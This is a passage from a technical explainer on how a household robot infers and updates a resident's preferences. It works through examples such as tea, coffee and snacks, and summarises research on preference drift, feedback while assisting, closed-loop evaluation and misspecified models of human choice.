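Both counts and weights can go out of date. Nine of the resident's ten coffees came in the first 30 evenings and only one in the next 70, so the resident seems to have almost given up coffee. A robot that gives every evening equal weight will be slow to detect the change.

One solution is to multiply all the old counts by a number slightly below one each day before adding the new evening's observations. With a daily weight of 0.97, an evening loses half its influence in about 23 days (log 0.5 / log 0.97). However long the robot stays, the total weight of its observations never exceeds that of 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33, new days.

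Faster forgetting helps the robot follow a lasting change but makes it more likely to overreact to a temporary one. The table compares three daily weights after the first 30 evenings, leaving out the starting counts and assuming the resident spaced their drinks evenly. In one case, the resident gives up coffee and the robot makes its estimate 30 evenings later. In the other, the resident has a cold and drinks only water for a week, after which they will go back to drinking it on 10% of evenings.

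| Daily weight | Time for old evidence to halve | Coffee estimate, 30 evenings after giving it up | Water estimate, after a week with a cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 15% | 27% |
| 0.97 | 23 days | 9% | 36% |
| 0.905 | 7 days | 1% | 56% |

Forgetting makes the robot's estimate less accurate when the resident's habits stay the same. If the resident always has a 60% chance of drinking tea, the estimate of a robot that never forgets will approach 60%. With a daily weight of 0.97, the estimate will keep varying by about 6 percentage points either way, and with a weight of 0.905, by about 11. Aliasghari and Nejat's system uses a sharper cutoff, training only on the last seven days so that it can adapt if, for example, the person's physical condition changes. For a choice made once an evening, that would be only seven observations.

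### Temporary deviations and lasting shifts

Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, tested how well a smart-home assistant copes with both kinds of change. When someone makes a vague request, such as "movie night", AdaHome looks for up to ten similar requests from the past. It gives each one the weight

w = S³ × exp(−0.1 × days)

where S measures how similar the two requests are in meaning. The time term halves the weight in about seven days. Because the formula cubes the similarity, a request with a similarity of 0.8 counts about half as much as an identical one. For each device, the system adds up the weights of the past requests for which the person wanted it on, then divides by the total weight. The result is the probability that the person wants the device on now. AdaHome asks the person to confirm or correct its plan, and stores the answer for next time.

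Suppose the resident asks for a movie night on four consecutive days, always in the same words. They want the lamp off for the first two and on for the third. After this one exception, the probability that they want it on is 37%, so AdaHome would leave it off on the fourth day. If the resident then asks for the lamp on a second time in a row, the probability rises to 55%, and AdaHome would switch it on the next day.

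The researchers tested AdaHome on 30 sequences of eight requests that they had written. In some sequences the preference stayed the same, in others it changed briefly and then went back, and in the rest it changed for good. They compared AdaHome with a system that retrieved similar requests, added them to a language model's prompt, and updated its stored preference whenever the person's choice changed. AdaHome followed the stable preferences 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other system. It returned to the original preference after 80% of the temporary changes, compared with 10%, and adapted to all of the lasting changes, compared with 30%. It adapted slightly more slowly, taking an average of 2.6 requests, compared with 2.0 for the other system.

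These results suggest that weighing several past choices works better than relying on the latest one, at least over short sequences, but they don't show what would happen after months. AdaHome selects the ten most similar requests before it considers their age, so if the resident has made nearly the same request a hundred times, the most recent ones might not be among the ten. The preferences also concerned only whether devices were on or off, and there was no long-term study with real users.

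### A memory that the resident can correct

A resident can also save the robot weeks of counting choices by telling it what has changed. "I've given up coffee" describes a lasting change and "not tonight, I have a cold" describes a temporary one, though the first drink the resident chooses after either remark might be the same.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, a system that stores this kind of information as short written notes about each user. When it receives a request, it looks for relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and it finds none, it asks a question before acting. If the user then corrects it, a language model either revises the most similar note or adds a new one. In one example, the system brings Kate a Coke because its notes list that as her favourite drink, and she tells it that she prefers tea when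 she is sleepy. It can now take her sleepiness into account without collecting separate counts for sleepy evenings.

The researchers also give a mathematical argument for combining questions with corrections. Suppose a person makes T requests and their preferences change K times. A system that doesn't receive corrections can keep using an outdated note because nothing prompts it to ask, so its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. If it updates its memory after the first mistake following each change, it makes at most K such mistakes. Questions deal with requests that are ambiguous from the start. If these make up a fraction γ of all requests, and the system asks k questions with m possible answers each, the expected number of mistakes on them is at most proportional to γT/mᵏ. The argument assumes that the questions divide the possibilities evenly and that each correction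 reveals the right action.

To test this, Liang and colleagues simulated 40 people asking a household robot to fetch or put away objects. The robot first learned each person's preferences. The researchers then changed the preferences and let the robot learn the new ones. After each learning stage, they tested it on new requests without allowing questions or corrections. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

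| Robot | After learning the original preferences | After the preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the robot that could only ask questions did worse than the one with no memory. Its notes had left it so confident that it almost stopped asking. But in a second test, on online shopping, the system that could only ask questions chose correctly 56.0% of the time after the change, compared with 27.0% for the one with no memory. In the household test, PAHF finished only slightly ahead of the robot that relied on corrections, but made fewer mistakes while first learning.

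The study's main weakness is that language models played the people in the household test and were set up to give feedback after mistakes. A real resident might drink the wrong tea without complaining. The robot would then keep its outdated note and might even count the evening as further evidence for it.

### An error or a new destination

A departure from routine may also be a mistake that the person would want to know about. Liao and colleagues designed their GPS system partly for people with cognitive impairments, who might get on the wrong bus. It detected unusual journeys by comparing two models, an approach that Liao, Fox and Kautz (2004) had introduced in an earlier paper of the same name. One model was trained on the person's routines, while the other used only the street map and general travel patterns. If the general model predicted the person's movements better, the system inferred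 that they were probably doing something new.

This would let the household robot use the marginal likelihood, which it normally discards. A low value means little by itself, since any detailed sequence of actions is improbable. But if a general model of how people behave in kitchens predicts the evening's actions much better than the model of this resident does, the resident is probably not following their usual routine.

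New behaviour is not necessarily a mistake, so the GPS system calculated

P(error) = P(novel) × P(error | novel)

The researchers set the second probability by hand instead of learning it from the data. They suggested zero for someone who seldom makes mistakes and a much higher value for someone with a cognitive disability. When the person's intended destination was known, they set the probability close to one, because an unfamiliar route to a familiar place is likely to be an error.

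In one test, the person told the system that he was going home but took a bus towards a friend's house. The two routes were the same for the first 700 seconds. When the bus turned off the route home, the estimated probability that he had made a mistake rose sharply. The researchers then ran the same journey through the system without telling it the destination. This time the system didn't detect a mistake, because the person often took that bus to visit his friend.

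The household robot would have the same difficulty if the resident reached for the coffee tin by mistake. Coffee is a familiar drink, so the robot would expect coffee unless the resident had already said they were making tea.

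## Learning while the robot is already helping

Up to this point the resident has made every choice in the record. But on the first evening that the robot puts out a cup of tea at five to eight, the resident doesn't open the kettle cupboard or reach for the tea tin, so the robot loses the actions that used to reveal the goal. It sees only whether the resident drinks tea that is already on the table.

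People may drink that tea even when they would have chosen something else. Suppose the robot puts out tea on each of the next hundred evenings because tea is the most likely choice. On 60 of them, the resident would have chosen tea anyway. On the other 40, they would have chosen water or coffee, but on 20 of those evenings they drink the tea because it is there. The robot therefore sees them drink tea on 80 evenings. Together with the 60 from the first hundred, these raise its estimate from 60% to 70%, and the estimate will approach 80% if the robot keeps doing this. The resident wants tea as often as before, but the robot has changed what they drink without being designed to.

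If the robot knew how often the resident accepts tea as a second choice, it could correct the record with fractional counts. Each cup of tea would count as three quarters of a choice of tea (60/80), and the remaining quarter would be split between water and coffee. But to learn that rate, the robot has to stop helping on some evenings. If it does nothing on one evening in ten, a hundred evenings give it ten unassisted choices, which is enough to estimate a 60% share for tea only to within about 15 percentage points.

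### What the resident does with the help

Drinking tea the robot made is weaker evidence that a resident wants tea than making it themselves. In the invented example, a resident who wants tea is twelve times as likely to reach for the tea tin as one who wants something else, but only twice as likely to drink tea the robot has poured.

If the resident puts the cup back in the cupboard, that is stronger evidence, but it has several possible explanations. They may want coffee, want tea at nine instead, or need the table for a jigsaw. If they carry the tea to the armchair, the robot probably chose the right drink and the wrong place. The robot can tell these cases apart only if it logs its own actions and their times alongside the resident's responses.

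What the resident still does unaided is also evidence. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people assembling pizzas while a robot passed them ingredients. Their method assumes that one set of preference weights explains both what the person does and what they want the robot to do. It treats each of the person's actions as a noisily rational choice among the available alternatives, and each button press approving a robot's action as a choice of that action over the robot's other options. In simulations, combining the two kinds of evidence improved preference estimates, and tests with real users showed a similar trend. However, sharing the weights is a strong assumption, since someone may enjoy cooking slowly and still want the robot to hurry.

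### How much silence shows

Often the resident will not react at all. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that this is evidence too, because people take over from a robot only when the improvement seems worth the effort. They model the probability of stepping in as

P(step in) = Φ(Q(own) − Q(robot) − c)

Q(own) is the value of what the person would do, Q(robot) is the average value of what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into a probability of 50%, 2 into 98% and −2 into 2%.

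Suppose the robot pours tea for a resident who was equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that a resident who wants coffee values it 3 units more than tea. If objecting takes 1 unit of effort, silence raises the probability that the resident wanted tea from 50% to 97%. If objecting takes 3 units, the probability rises to only 67%, and if it takes 5, to 51%. Months of silence from a resident who finds it hard to get up may therefore provide almost no evidence of what they want.

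In this model the person decides before seeing the robot's action, so not stepping in may reflect what they expected the robot to do rather than what it did. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on four simulated control tasks, where it matched or beat every method they compared it with after 15 practice runs. The simulated people stepped in according to the same formula the method uses, which gave it an advantage it might not have with real people.

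In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people's corrections depend on the robot's past performance. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes in matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the rest. People supervising the worse robot tended to withhold corrections it needed, while those supervising the better one were more likely to give corrections it didn't need. The researchers had predicted the reverse. If this happened at home, a robot that had performed badly for weeks would receive fewer of the corrections it needed, and would become more confident if it treated silence as approval.

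The meaning of a person's silence can also change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a training strategy in which people praise a good action less as the learner adopts it. A resident who thanked the robot for tea during the first week and then stopped may still be just as pleased with the tea. A review, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that their silence meant approval and others that it meant disapproval. To perform well, the learner had to interpret each group's silence as that group had been told it would be understood.

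One alternative is to let people say when their silence means approval. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) argues that learning from everything a teacher leaves uncorrected assumes the teacher can always correct bad behaviour. Its method lets the teacher choose which uncorrected parts of a robot's movement to use for training. A resident could similarly tell the robot, "I drank it, but I'd rather have had coffee."

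### Scoring a robot against a fixed record

None of this affects a test in which the robot never acts. Researchers can record a routine, train a model on some of the days, and check its predictions against the others. Patel and Chernova (2022), in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling*, built such a record, HOMER. They asked 21 online workers when they did various household activities on a typical day, and collected step-by-step scripts for those activities from 23 participants. From these they generated more than 50 days of object movements in each of five simulated households. A prediction was correct if it matched a move the user would have made without help.

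In *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023) released HOMER+, which has three households with more variation in each. The same person might eat cereal on some mornings and oatmeal on others. They also introduced SLaTe-PRO, a neural network that compresses each change in the house, and the person's current activity if known, into a short list of numbers. It predicts the next few lists from the earlier ones and the time of day, then converts its predictions back into object locations. If the person has already had breakfast, for example, it can learn not to predict that the cereal bowl will be used again.

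The researchers trained SLaTe-PRO on 60 days from each household and tested it on ten more days. They measured its accuracy with the *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of predicted moves that were right) with *recall* (the share of actual moves that the model predicted). SLaTe-PRO scored 0.57, or 0.60 when it could ask questions, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method. Accuracy depended heavily on how regular the behavior was. One simulated person used toothpaste at almost the same time every day, and every method scored 0.97 for that object.

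More recent tests use more realistic records, but the person still cannot respond to the robot. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds stray object movements to HOMER+, because people also move things outside planned activities. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) uses five days of video of one person's desk routine. Its researchers labelled each sampled frame with the most natural way to help, such as delivering the milk, or marked that the robot should do nothing.

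### Letting the simulated user respond

When a robot is tested on a fixed record, its mistakes don't change what it sees next. If it wrongly predicts at 7.40 that the resident needs a cup, it loses a point, and at 7.50 it sees the kitchen as the resident left it. In a real kitchen, the cup the robot fetched would still be on the table, and the robot would have to predict what happens next in a situation that may never have occurred in its training data.

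Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, give a mathematical model of how such mistakes could build up. The robot starts with an error rate of ε₀, and each mistake raises the rate by k, so it takes S = (1 − ε₀)/k mistakes to reach 100%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot errs at every step from

t = ((√(L/2) + √(L/2 + 4ε₀S)) / 2ε₀)²

where L = ln(1/δ). With a starting error rate of 10% and an increase of one percentage point per mistake, there is a 95% chance of complete failure by about step 1,350. At one step every ten minutes from six in the morning until midnight, that is twelve and a half days. But the model assumes that nothing ever lowers the error rate, so the collapse follows almost directly from the assumption.

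Help can also change what a person tries to do. In one of the paper's examples, someone in a hurry always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. When a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A resident who no longer has to make tea might use the time to slice some fruit, but a robot optimised for the old routine would keep bringing crisps. Patel and Chernova prove that the best robot for the recorded goals can do no better than one that takes such changes into account, and may do worse.

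To measure the effect of the robot's actions, they built a *closed-loop* test, in which each action changes the house and the user can respond. It uses the three HOMER+ households over several weeks. The robot watches for the first five days, then starts to help, and retrains every five days on all the events so far. When the robot moves an object in a way that doesn't match the user's next planned move for that object, a language model generates the user's response from the day's events so far and the user's planned moves for the next two hours. The user can accept the placement, undo it, or redirect the object to where they need it. A simpler scripted user never responds directly, but skips any move the robot has already made and fetches objects from wherever the robot left them.

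The researchers compared each run with the moves the user would have made alone. Suppose there were 100 such moves. The robot makes 30 of them correctly, misplaces 10 objects that the user then has to fetch, and makes 10 other placements that the user reverses. It saves a net 20% of the user's moves (30 minus 10) and *perturbs* 10%. Its F1 score, which also counts the 60 moves it missed, is 0.43.

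SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 on the fixed record to 0.264 with the scripted user and 0.216 with the language-model user. STREAK, a 2025 method by Bartoli, Doğan and Leite, fell from 0.677 to 0.296 and 0.002. STREAK predicts the next arrangement of objects from the current one alone, and its training method is meant to cope with changing routines. The tests with users don't count errors in exactly the same way as the test on the fixed record, but the effect on the user's workload also supports the conclusion that both methods did worse with users.

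| Robot | Net moves saved, language-model user | Moves perturbed, language-model user | Net moves saved, scripted user | Moves perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |

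The *oracle* is given every move the user will make, but it acts only one ten-minute step ahead and cannot help with several moves in quick succession. A saving of 44.4% is therefore close to the most any robot could achieve in this test. For every 100 moves the user would have made alone, STREAK created a net 160 more, even though Patel and Chernova limited it to two actions per step.

### How GAP works

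Patel and Chernova's system, GAP (Grounding, Anticipation, and Planning), first turns the log into a list of goals. A language model reads each day's object movements, divides them into episodes and names the goal of each. It can reuse, merge or rename goals, so "cereal for breakfast" might become "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after a few days of oatmeal.

For each goal, GAP builds a *task graph* of the steps the person usually takes. Each step moves an object to a place, and each link between steps has a probability estimated from past days. Unseen links get a small starting count, as in a Dirichlet prior. The graph for tea might lead from moving the kettle to moving the cup and then the milk.

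During the day, GAP tracks the person's current goals with a particle filter of 1,000 weighted guesses. Each guess can include up to three unfinished goals, since people often do several things at once. When the person moves something, the filter allows for them continuing a goal, starting a new one, or doing something unclear, and it gives the unclear case a fixed probability of 0.001. When the robot moves something, the filter marks that step as done in some of the guesses. If the person then reverses the move, the filter reduces the weight of those guesses. For example, if the robot moved a cup that had a 90% probability of being part of making tea and the person moved it back, their weight would fall to about a thousandth of what it was.

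A separate neural network learns from the order and timing of past goals to predict which goal the person will start next and when. With the language-model user, about a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for later goals. GAP's precision was 0.53 for these actions and 0.62 for those that helped with current goals.

GAP then chooses which predicted moves to make. It discards those with a probability below 10% and scores the rest on whether the earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right, and how often the person has accepted that placement before. At first, it acts up to 30 minutes early. Each success lengthens this lead time by about 1.7 minutes and each rejection shortens it by about 3.3, so the lead time settles where the person rejects about one placement in three. After a rejection, GAP also becomes less likely to repeat the same placement that day.

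If the resident returns the robot's cup to the cupboard, GAP can revise its guess about tonight's goal, act later tomorrow, and lower its estimate of how welcome a cup on the table is. Comparison with a baseline that uses only a language model suggests that the goal list alone doesn't explain GAP's success. Both systems use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already two years old, so a newer model might reduce the difference between them.

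### Which days to learn from

Patel and Chernova trained a variant only on the user's moves and the robot actions that the user had accepted, to keep the robot's mistakes out of its training data. This variant did worse with the scripted user, saving 14.3 percentage points fewer moves and perturbing 19.1 points more. They suggest that leaving out the rejected actions makes the training data less like the situations the robot will face. The robot will sometimes put a cup in the wrong place, and it needs examples of what happens next.

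Removing refusals causes a more obvious problem for a robot that counts drinks. Of the 100 evenings when the robot put out tea, the resident drank it on 80 and refused it on 20. If the robot deletes the evenings with refusals, its record shows the resident drinking tea on every remaining evening.

Patel and Chernova also tested robots that trained on unassisted behaviour and began helping only in the last five days. With the scripted user, GAP saved 36.1% of moves this way, compared with 30.8% when it learned from assisted days, and SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2%, compared with 16.6%. But GAP also perturbed more moves, 16.0% compared with 10.1%, perhaps because its training included fewer rejections. STREAK saved only 0.4%, down from 20.3%, so it seems to have benefited from training on the changes it caused.

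### What a routine-matching score leaves out

The closed-loop test used a language model in place of a real user. The model was told to minimise effort and to undo a placement mainly when leaving it would do harm, such as letting food spoil, so its acceptance often meant only that the placement was tolerable. Unlike the model, Wang and colleagues' participants withheld corrections from a robot with a bad record. Patel and Chernova recommend testing with real users. *PACT* (2026) also simulates people over several days, and its protocol includes a comparison with real participants' intentions. This comparison can show whether the simulated behaviour is realistic, but not necessarily what people prefer, because they can intend to do things they would rather not do.

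The test also covers only three households and weights all moves equally. HOMER+ does not include lasting changes in routine, such as a simulated resident giving up coffee. The user also cannot adopt a new goal, such as the vegetable omelette, but can sometimes act on a planned goal early.

Patel and Chernova define the benefit of a robot as the value it adds for the person minus any increase in costs. But the user's goals hardly change in the simulation, so the added value is close to zero by design, and the test measures only how much effort the robot saves. The standard of success is the recorded routine, whether it reflects a preference, a habit or a bias.

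The resident may have eaten crisps on 70 evenings because they prefer crisps, or because they prefer fruit but often reach for the packet beside the chair. Even if the resident prefers fruit, a robot that puts out crisps every evening matches 70% of the record, while one that puts out fruit matches only 30%.

In a real home, the robot could also make the bias stronger. Suppose the resident prefers fruit, but the robot puts an open packet of crisps beside the chair every evening. The resident now takes crisps without thinking on 80 evenings out of a hundred, up from 60. If they still choose fruit three times out of four on the other 20, they eat crisps on 85 evenings in total. The robot's predictions are right more often, even though the resident still prefers fruit.

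## How more days can make the robot surer of the wrong preference

A robot can learn the wrong preference from the record even if it never touches the snacks and so has no effect on what is recorded. The resident from the earlier example prefers fruit but often reaches without thinking for the crisps beside the chair. Suppose they value fruit above crisps by 1 unit of utility and reach for the crisps without thinking on 59 evenings in a hundred. On the other 41, they choose by noisy rationality with β = 1, which means they pick fruit 73% of the time. Altogether, they eat crisps on 70% of evenings.

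### Thirty evenings of snacks

The robot doesn't know about the reaching and assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 every evening. To keep the arithmetic short, we let it consider only two hypotheses, "fruit is better by 1" and "crisps are better by 1", which start out equally likely. It expects the resident to eat crisps 27% of the time if fruit is better and 73% if crisps are. One evening of crisps therefore multiplies the odds that crisps are better by about 2.72, and one evening of fruit divides them by the same number. The natural logarithm of the odds, the *log odds*, is easier to follow because it rises by 1 after crisps and falls by 1 after fruit.

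With crisps on 70% of evenings, the log odds rise by an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 an evening. After 30 evenings, 21 with crisps and 9 with fruit, they reach 12. Since e¹² is about 163,000, the robot wrongly puts the odds that the resident prefers crisps at about 163,000 to 1. After 100 evenings, the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

The resident could, by chance, eat fruit often enough to keep the robot from this mistake, but that becomes less likely the longer the robot watches. The chance that the resident eats fruit at least as often as crisps is 1.7% over 30 evenings and about one in 45,000 over 100. A strong prior only delays the mistake. If the robot started with odds of a thousand to one that the resident prefers fruit, it would typically be down to even odds after about 17 evenings.

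Letting the robot consider more hypotheses doesn't help either. If it allows for any gap in utility between fruit and crisps, its best estimate is still 0.85 in favour of crisps, when the true gap is 1 in favour of fruit. The margin of error shrinks from about 0.40 after 30 evenings to 0.22 after 100 and 0.07 after 1,000.

### Why slips average out but a bias does not

The robot's problem is *misspecification*: no hypothesis it considers describes how the resident really chooses. Bayes' rule still picks a winner, and the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* shows which one it will be:

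D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) is how often the person makes choice x, and q(x) is how often they would make it under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if the two match, and it grows as the hypothesis predicts the person's choices worse. In the snack example, it is 0.002 for "crisps are better by 1" and 0.402 for "fruit is better by 1". The difference, 0.4, is the robot's average gain in log odds per evening.

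The same holds for any two hypotheses, as long as the evenings are independent and the resident's habits don't change. Over many evenings, the average gain approaches the difference between the two divergences, so the hypothesis with the smallest divergence ends up with nearly all the probability, provided it started with some. If one hypothesis is exactly right, its divergence is zero and it becomes the most probable, which is why people expect more data to help. Under misspecification, the most probable hypothesis is only the one on the list that predicts best, and it may have the utilities backwards.

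Random slips slow the robot's learning but don't lead it to the wrong preference, because a slip is as likely to produce fruit as crisps. Suppose there is no packet beside the chair, but on one evening in five the resident picks up a snack at random. They then eat crisps on about 31.5% of evenings instead of 27%, and the robot's evidence for fruit grows by an average of 0.37 an evening instead of 0.46. Reaching for the packet, however, always produces crisps, so it can lead the robot to the wrong preference if it happens often enough. If the resident does so on 31 evenings in a hundred, the robot will still get the right answer in the end, but at 32 it will get the wrong one.

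Near that point, the robot can become confident by chance. If the resident eats crisps on exactly half of evenings, both hypotheses are equally far from the truth and the log odds drift at random. After 100 evenings they will typically be about 10 away from zero in either direction, so the robot would put odds of about 22,000 to 1 on one of the two hypotheses.

### Worse than not watching

The robot in the snack example would have done better to ignore the whole month. We can measure this with *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gives to the true hypothesis, where lower is better. The robot's log loss rises from 0.69 before the first evening to 12 after the thirtieth.

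Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that the same thing can happen in larger problems. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's true rewards to check the answer. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions per situation. Three of the situations gave rewards, and each reward could take four values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions.

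A rational person in these problems plans with the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

The value of situation s is what the person can expect from the best action a, counting both the immediate reward r and the value of the next situation s′. The *discount rate* γ makes later rewards count for less. The researchers simulated each bias by changing one part of the equation. Lowering γ made the person short-sighted, for example, and inflating the probability of good outcomes made them optimistic. Other changes made people overestimate their control over events, weigh losses differently from gains, or judge an experience by its best moment. The robot watched up to 30 actions and then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so its errors came from the choice model, not from approximations in the calculation.

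When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences became much worse and could be worse than the prior. An example from a separate grid problem shows why. A short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

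In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a robot that correctly assumed the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for that bias.

### What a known bias can reveal

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a person easier to learn from if the robot models it correctly. After seeing 30 actions, the robot learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every bias they tried, except the one based on losses and gains.

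In their driving simulation, a car has to merge, and the driver's rewards take one of four forms, which differ partly in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars in every case, so the robot learns almost nothing about the rewards. Its log loss is 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing evenly among the four. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they value speed enough, and otherwise merges. Seeing which they do halves the robot's log loss to 0.690.

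Mistakes at home can be informative for the same reason. Someone who always picks the better snack will choose fruit every evening whether they prefer it by 0.5 or by 2. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, they would choose fruit on 62% of evenings in the first case and 88% in the second, so the robot could learn the size of the preference from how often they make mistakes.

Even the original 30 evenings would have led the robot to the right answer if it had known how often the resident reaches for the packet. Crisps would then be likely under either hypothesis, so each evening of crisps would add only 0.24 to the log odds that the resident prefers crisps, while each evening of fruit would still subtract 1. The final odds would be about 53 to 1 in favour of fruit. Chan and colleagues stress that taking full advantage of a bias requires a precise model of it, and their results come entirely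 from simulations.

### Which errors are harmless

In a 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in a choice model leave the conclusion intact, assuming unlimited data. The lower of their two standards is that the course of action that is best under the inferred rewards is also best under the true ones. Noisy rationality meets this standard whenever the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the exact frequencies. This is why the robot could still get the preference right if the resident reached for the packet on 31 evenings, but not if the resident did so on 32.

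The higher standard is that the inferred rewards put every possible course of action in the right order, not just the best one. Assuming noisy rationality meets this standard only if the person is noisily rational and the robot is wrong only about the value of β. Suppose that on 25 of the resident's 30 evenings of water, they drank from a jug that happened to be on the table. On the evenings when they stopped to choose, they had tea 60 times, coffee 10 times and water 5 times. The robot correctly ranks tea first, but it ranks water above coffee because it counts all 30 evenings of water, and this mistake will matter when the tea runs out.

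A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors, even by the lower standard. Almost no choice model tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of the effects of the person's actions. If the resident eats crisps without thinking ahead to the heartburn they will cause at midnight, a robot that assumes the resident did think ahead will infer that they don't mind heartburn. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily.

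The person can also be wrong about the robot. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, studied robots that learn from people's ratings of the robots' behaviour. In one simulation, the person believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Methods that assumed the person understood the robot inferred roughly the opposite of the person's true rewards.

The researchers then asked online participants to rate a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. It can stay dry under an umbrella, but then it may spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each group. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee, although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. A method that inferred people's beliefs along with their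 preferences found this same difference in preference, while a version that ignored their beliefs found the reverse. The groups were small, but a robot at home could easily confuse beliefs with preferences in the same way. A resident who takes the tea tray from the robot may like having tea brought to them but expect the robot to drop the cup.

### Whether small errors stay small

In these theorems an inferred reward function is either right or wrong, so they don't settle whether a slightly wrong choice model produces a slightly wrong answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a fairly hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the choice model by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, and the error in the rewards by squared distance.

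In the worst case, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the rewards. But the paper's proof of this relies on an invented person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. The paper also proves that the expected error in the rewards is at most 2/c times the error in the model if the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards as the rewards change, and c measures how sharply. In the paper's experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

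The resident in the snack example doesn't meet that condition. They will eat crisps on at least 59% of evenings however little they like them, so the curve flattens out where it should keep falling.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open how often the condition holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, a gap of 1 in favour of fruit is far from a gap of 5, although both always favour fruit. Two gaps of 0.1 count as close together even when they are in opposite directions. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero only when two reward functions rank every course of action in the same order. Using this measure, they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. This is the safer assumption for a household robot,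 because a resident's habits may not satisfy Hong and colleagues' condition.

### Learning how reliable the person is

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the practical question as how much misspecification a designer has to remove before the inferences are accurate. β is the easiest part of noisy rationality to correct. Many systems set it to 1, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave people a known goal, such as reaching squares of a certain colour on a grid, and found the β that best explained how those people pursued it. The researchers then used that β to infer goals they had not been told.

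An estimate of β that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. In the snack example, each evening changes the log odds by β, so 30 evenings with β = 3 would bring them to 36 instead of the 12 reached with β = 1. With β = 0.1 they would reach only 1.2, or odds of about 3 to 1. The robot would still favour crisps, but it would be unsure enough to ask. However, a low β only delays the overconfidence. After 300 evenings with β = 0.1, the robot would be as confident as it was after 30 with β = 1.

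Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on simulated people with biases. Estimating β improved the results for short-sighted people and for those who judged an experience by its best moment, but not for optimists. A robot that estimated β often still did much worse than one that knew the true bias. In a study with seven real users, estimating β helped when they steered through a grid with slippery controls. It made little difference when they compared two routes, which they already did almost perfectly.

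Whether this would help the snack robot depends on the setting in which it estimates β. Suppose someone tells the robot that the resident prefers fruit by 1, and it then watches them choose beside the open packet. They usually eat the snack they like less, which no positive β can explain, so the best estimate is zero. The robot would rightly conclude that it can't learn what the resident prefers from these choices. If it instead estimated β from the resident's answers to questions at the kitchen table, it might get 1 and repeat the original mistake. The robot also needs to know at least one preference already, because it can't separate β from the gap in utility using the snack counts alone.

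*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets β separately for each choice. The choices are human comparisons of the kind used to train language models. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced each choice, and the higher that probability, the lower the β. The researchers built training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. Models trained with a fixed β answered only about 2% of test questions correctly, compared with 68% for models trained with the researchers' method and 42% for a model with no such training.

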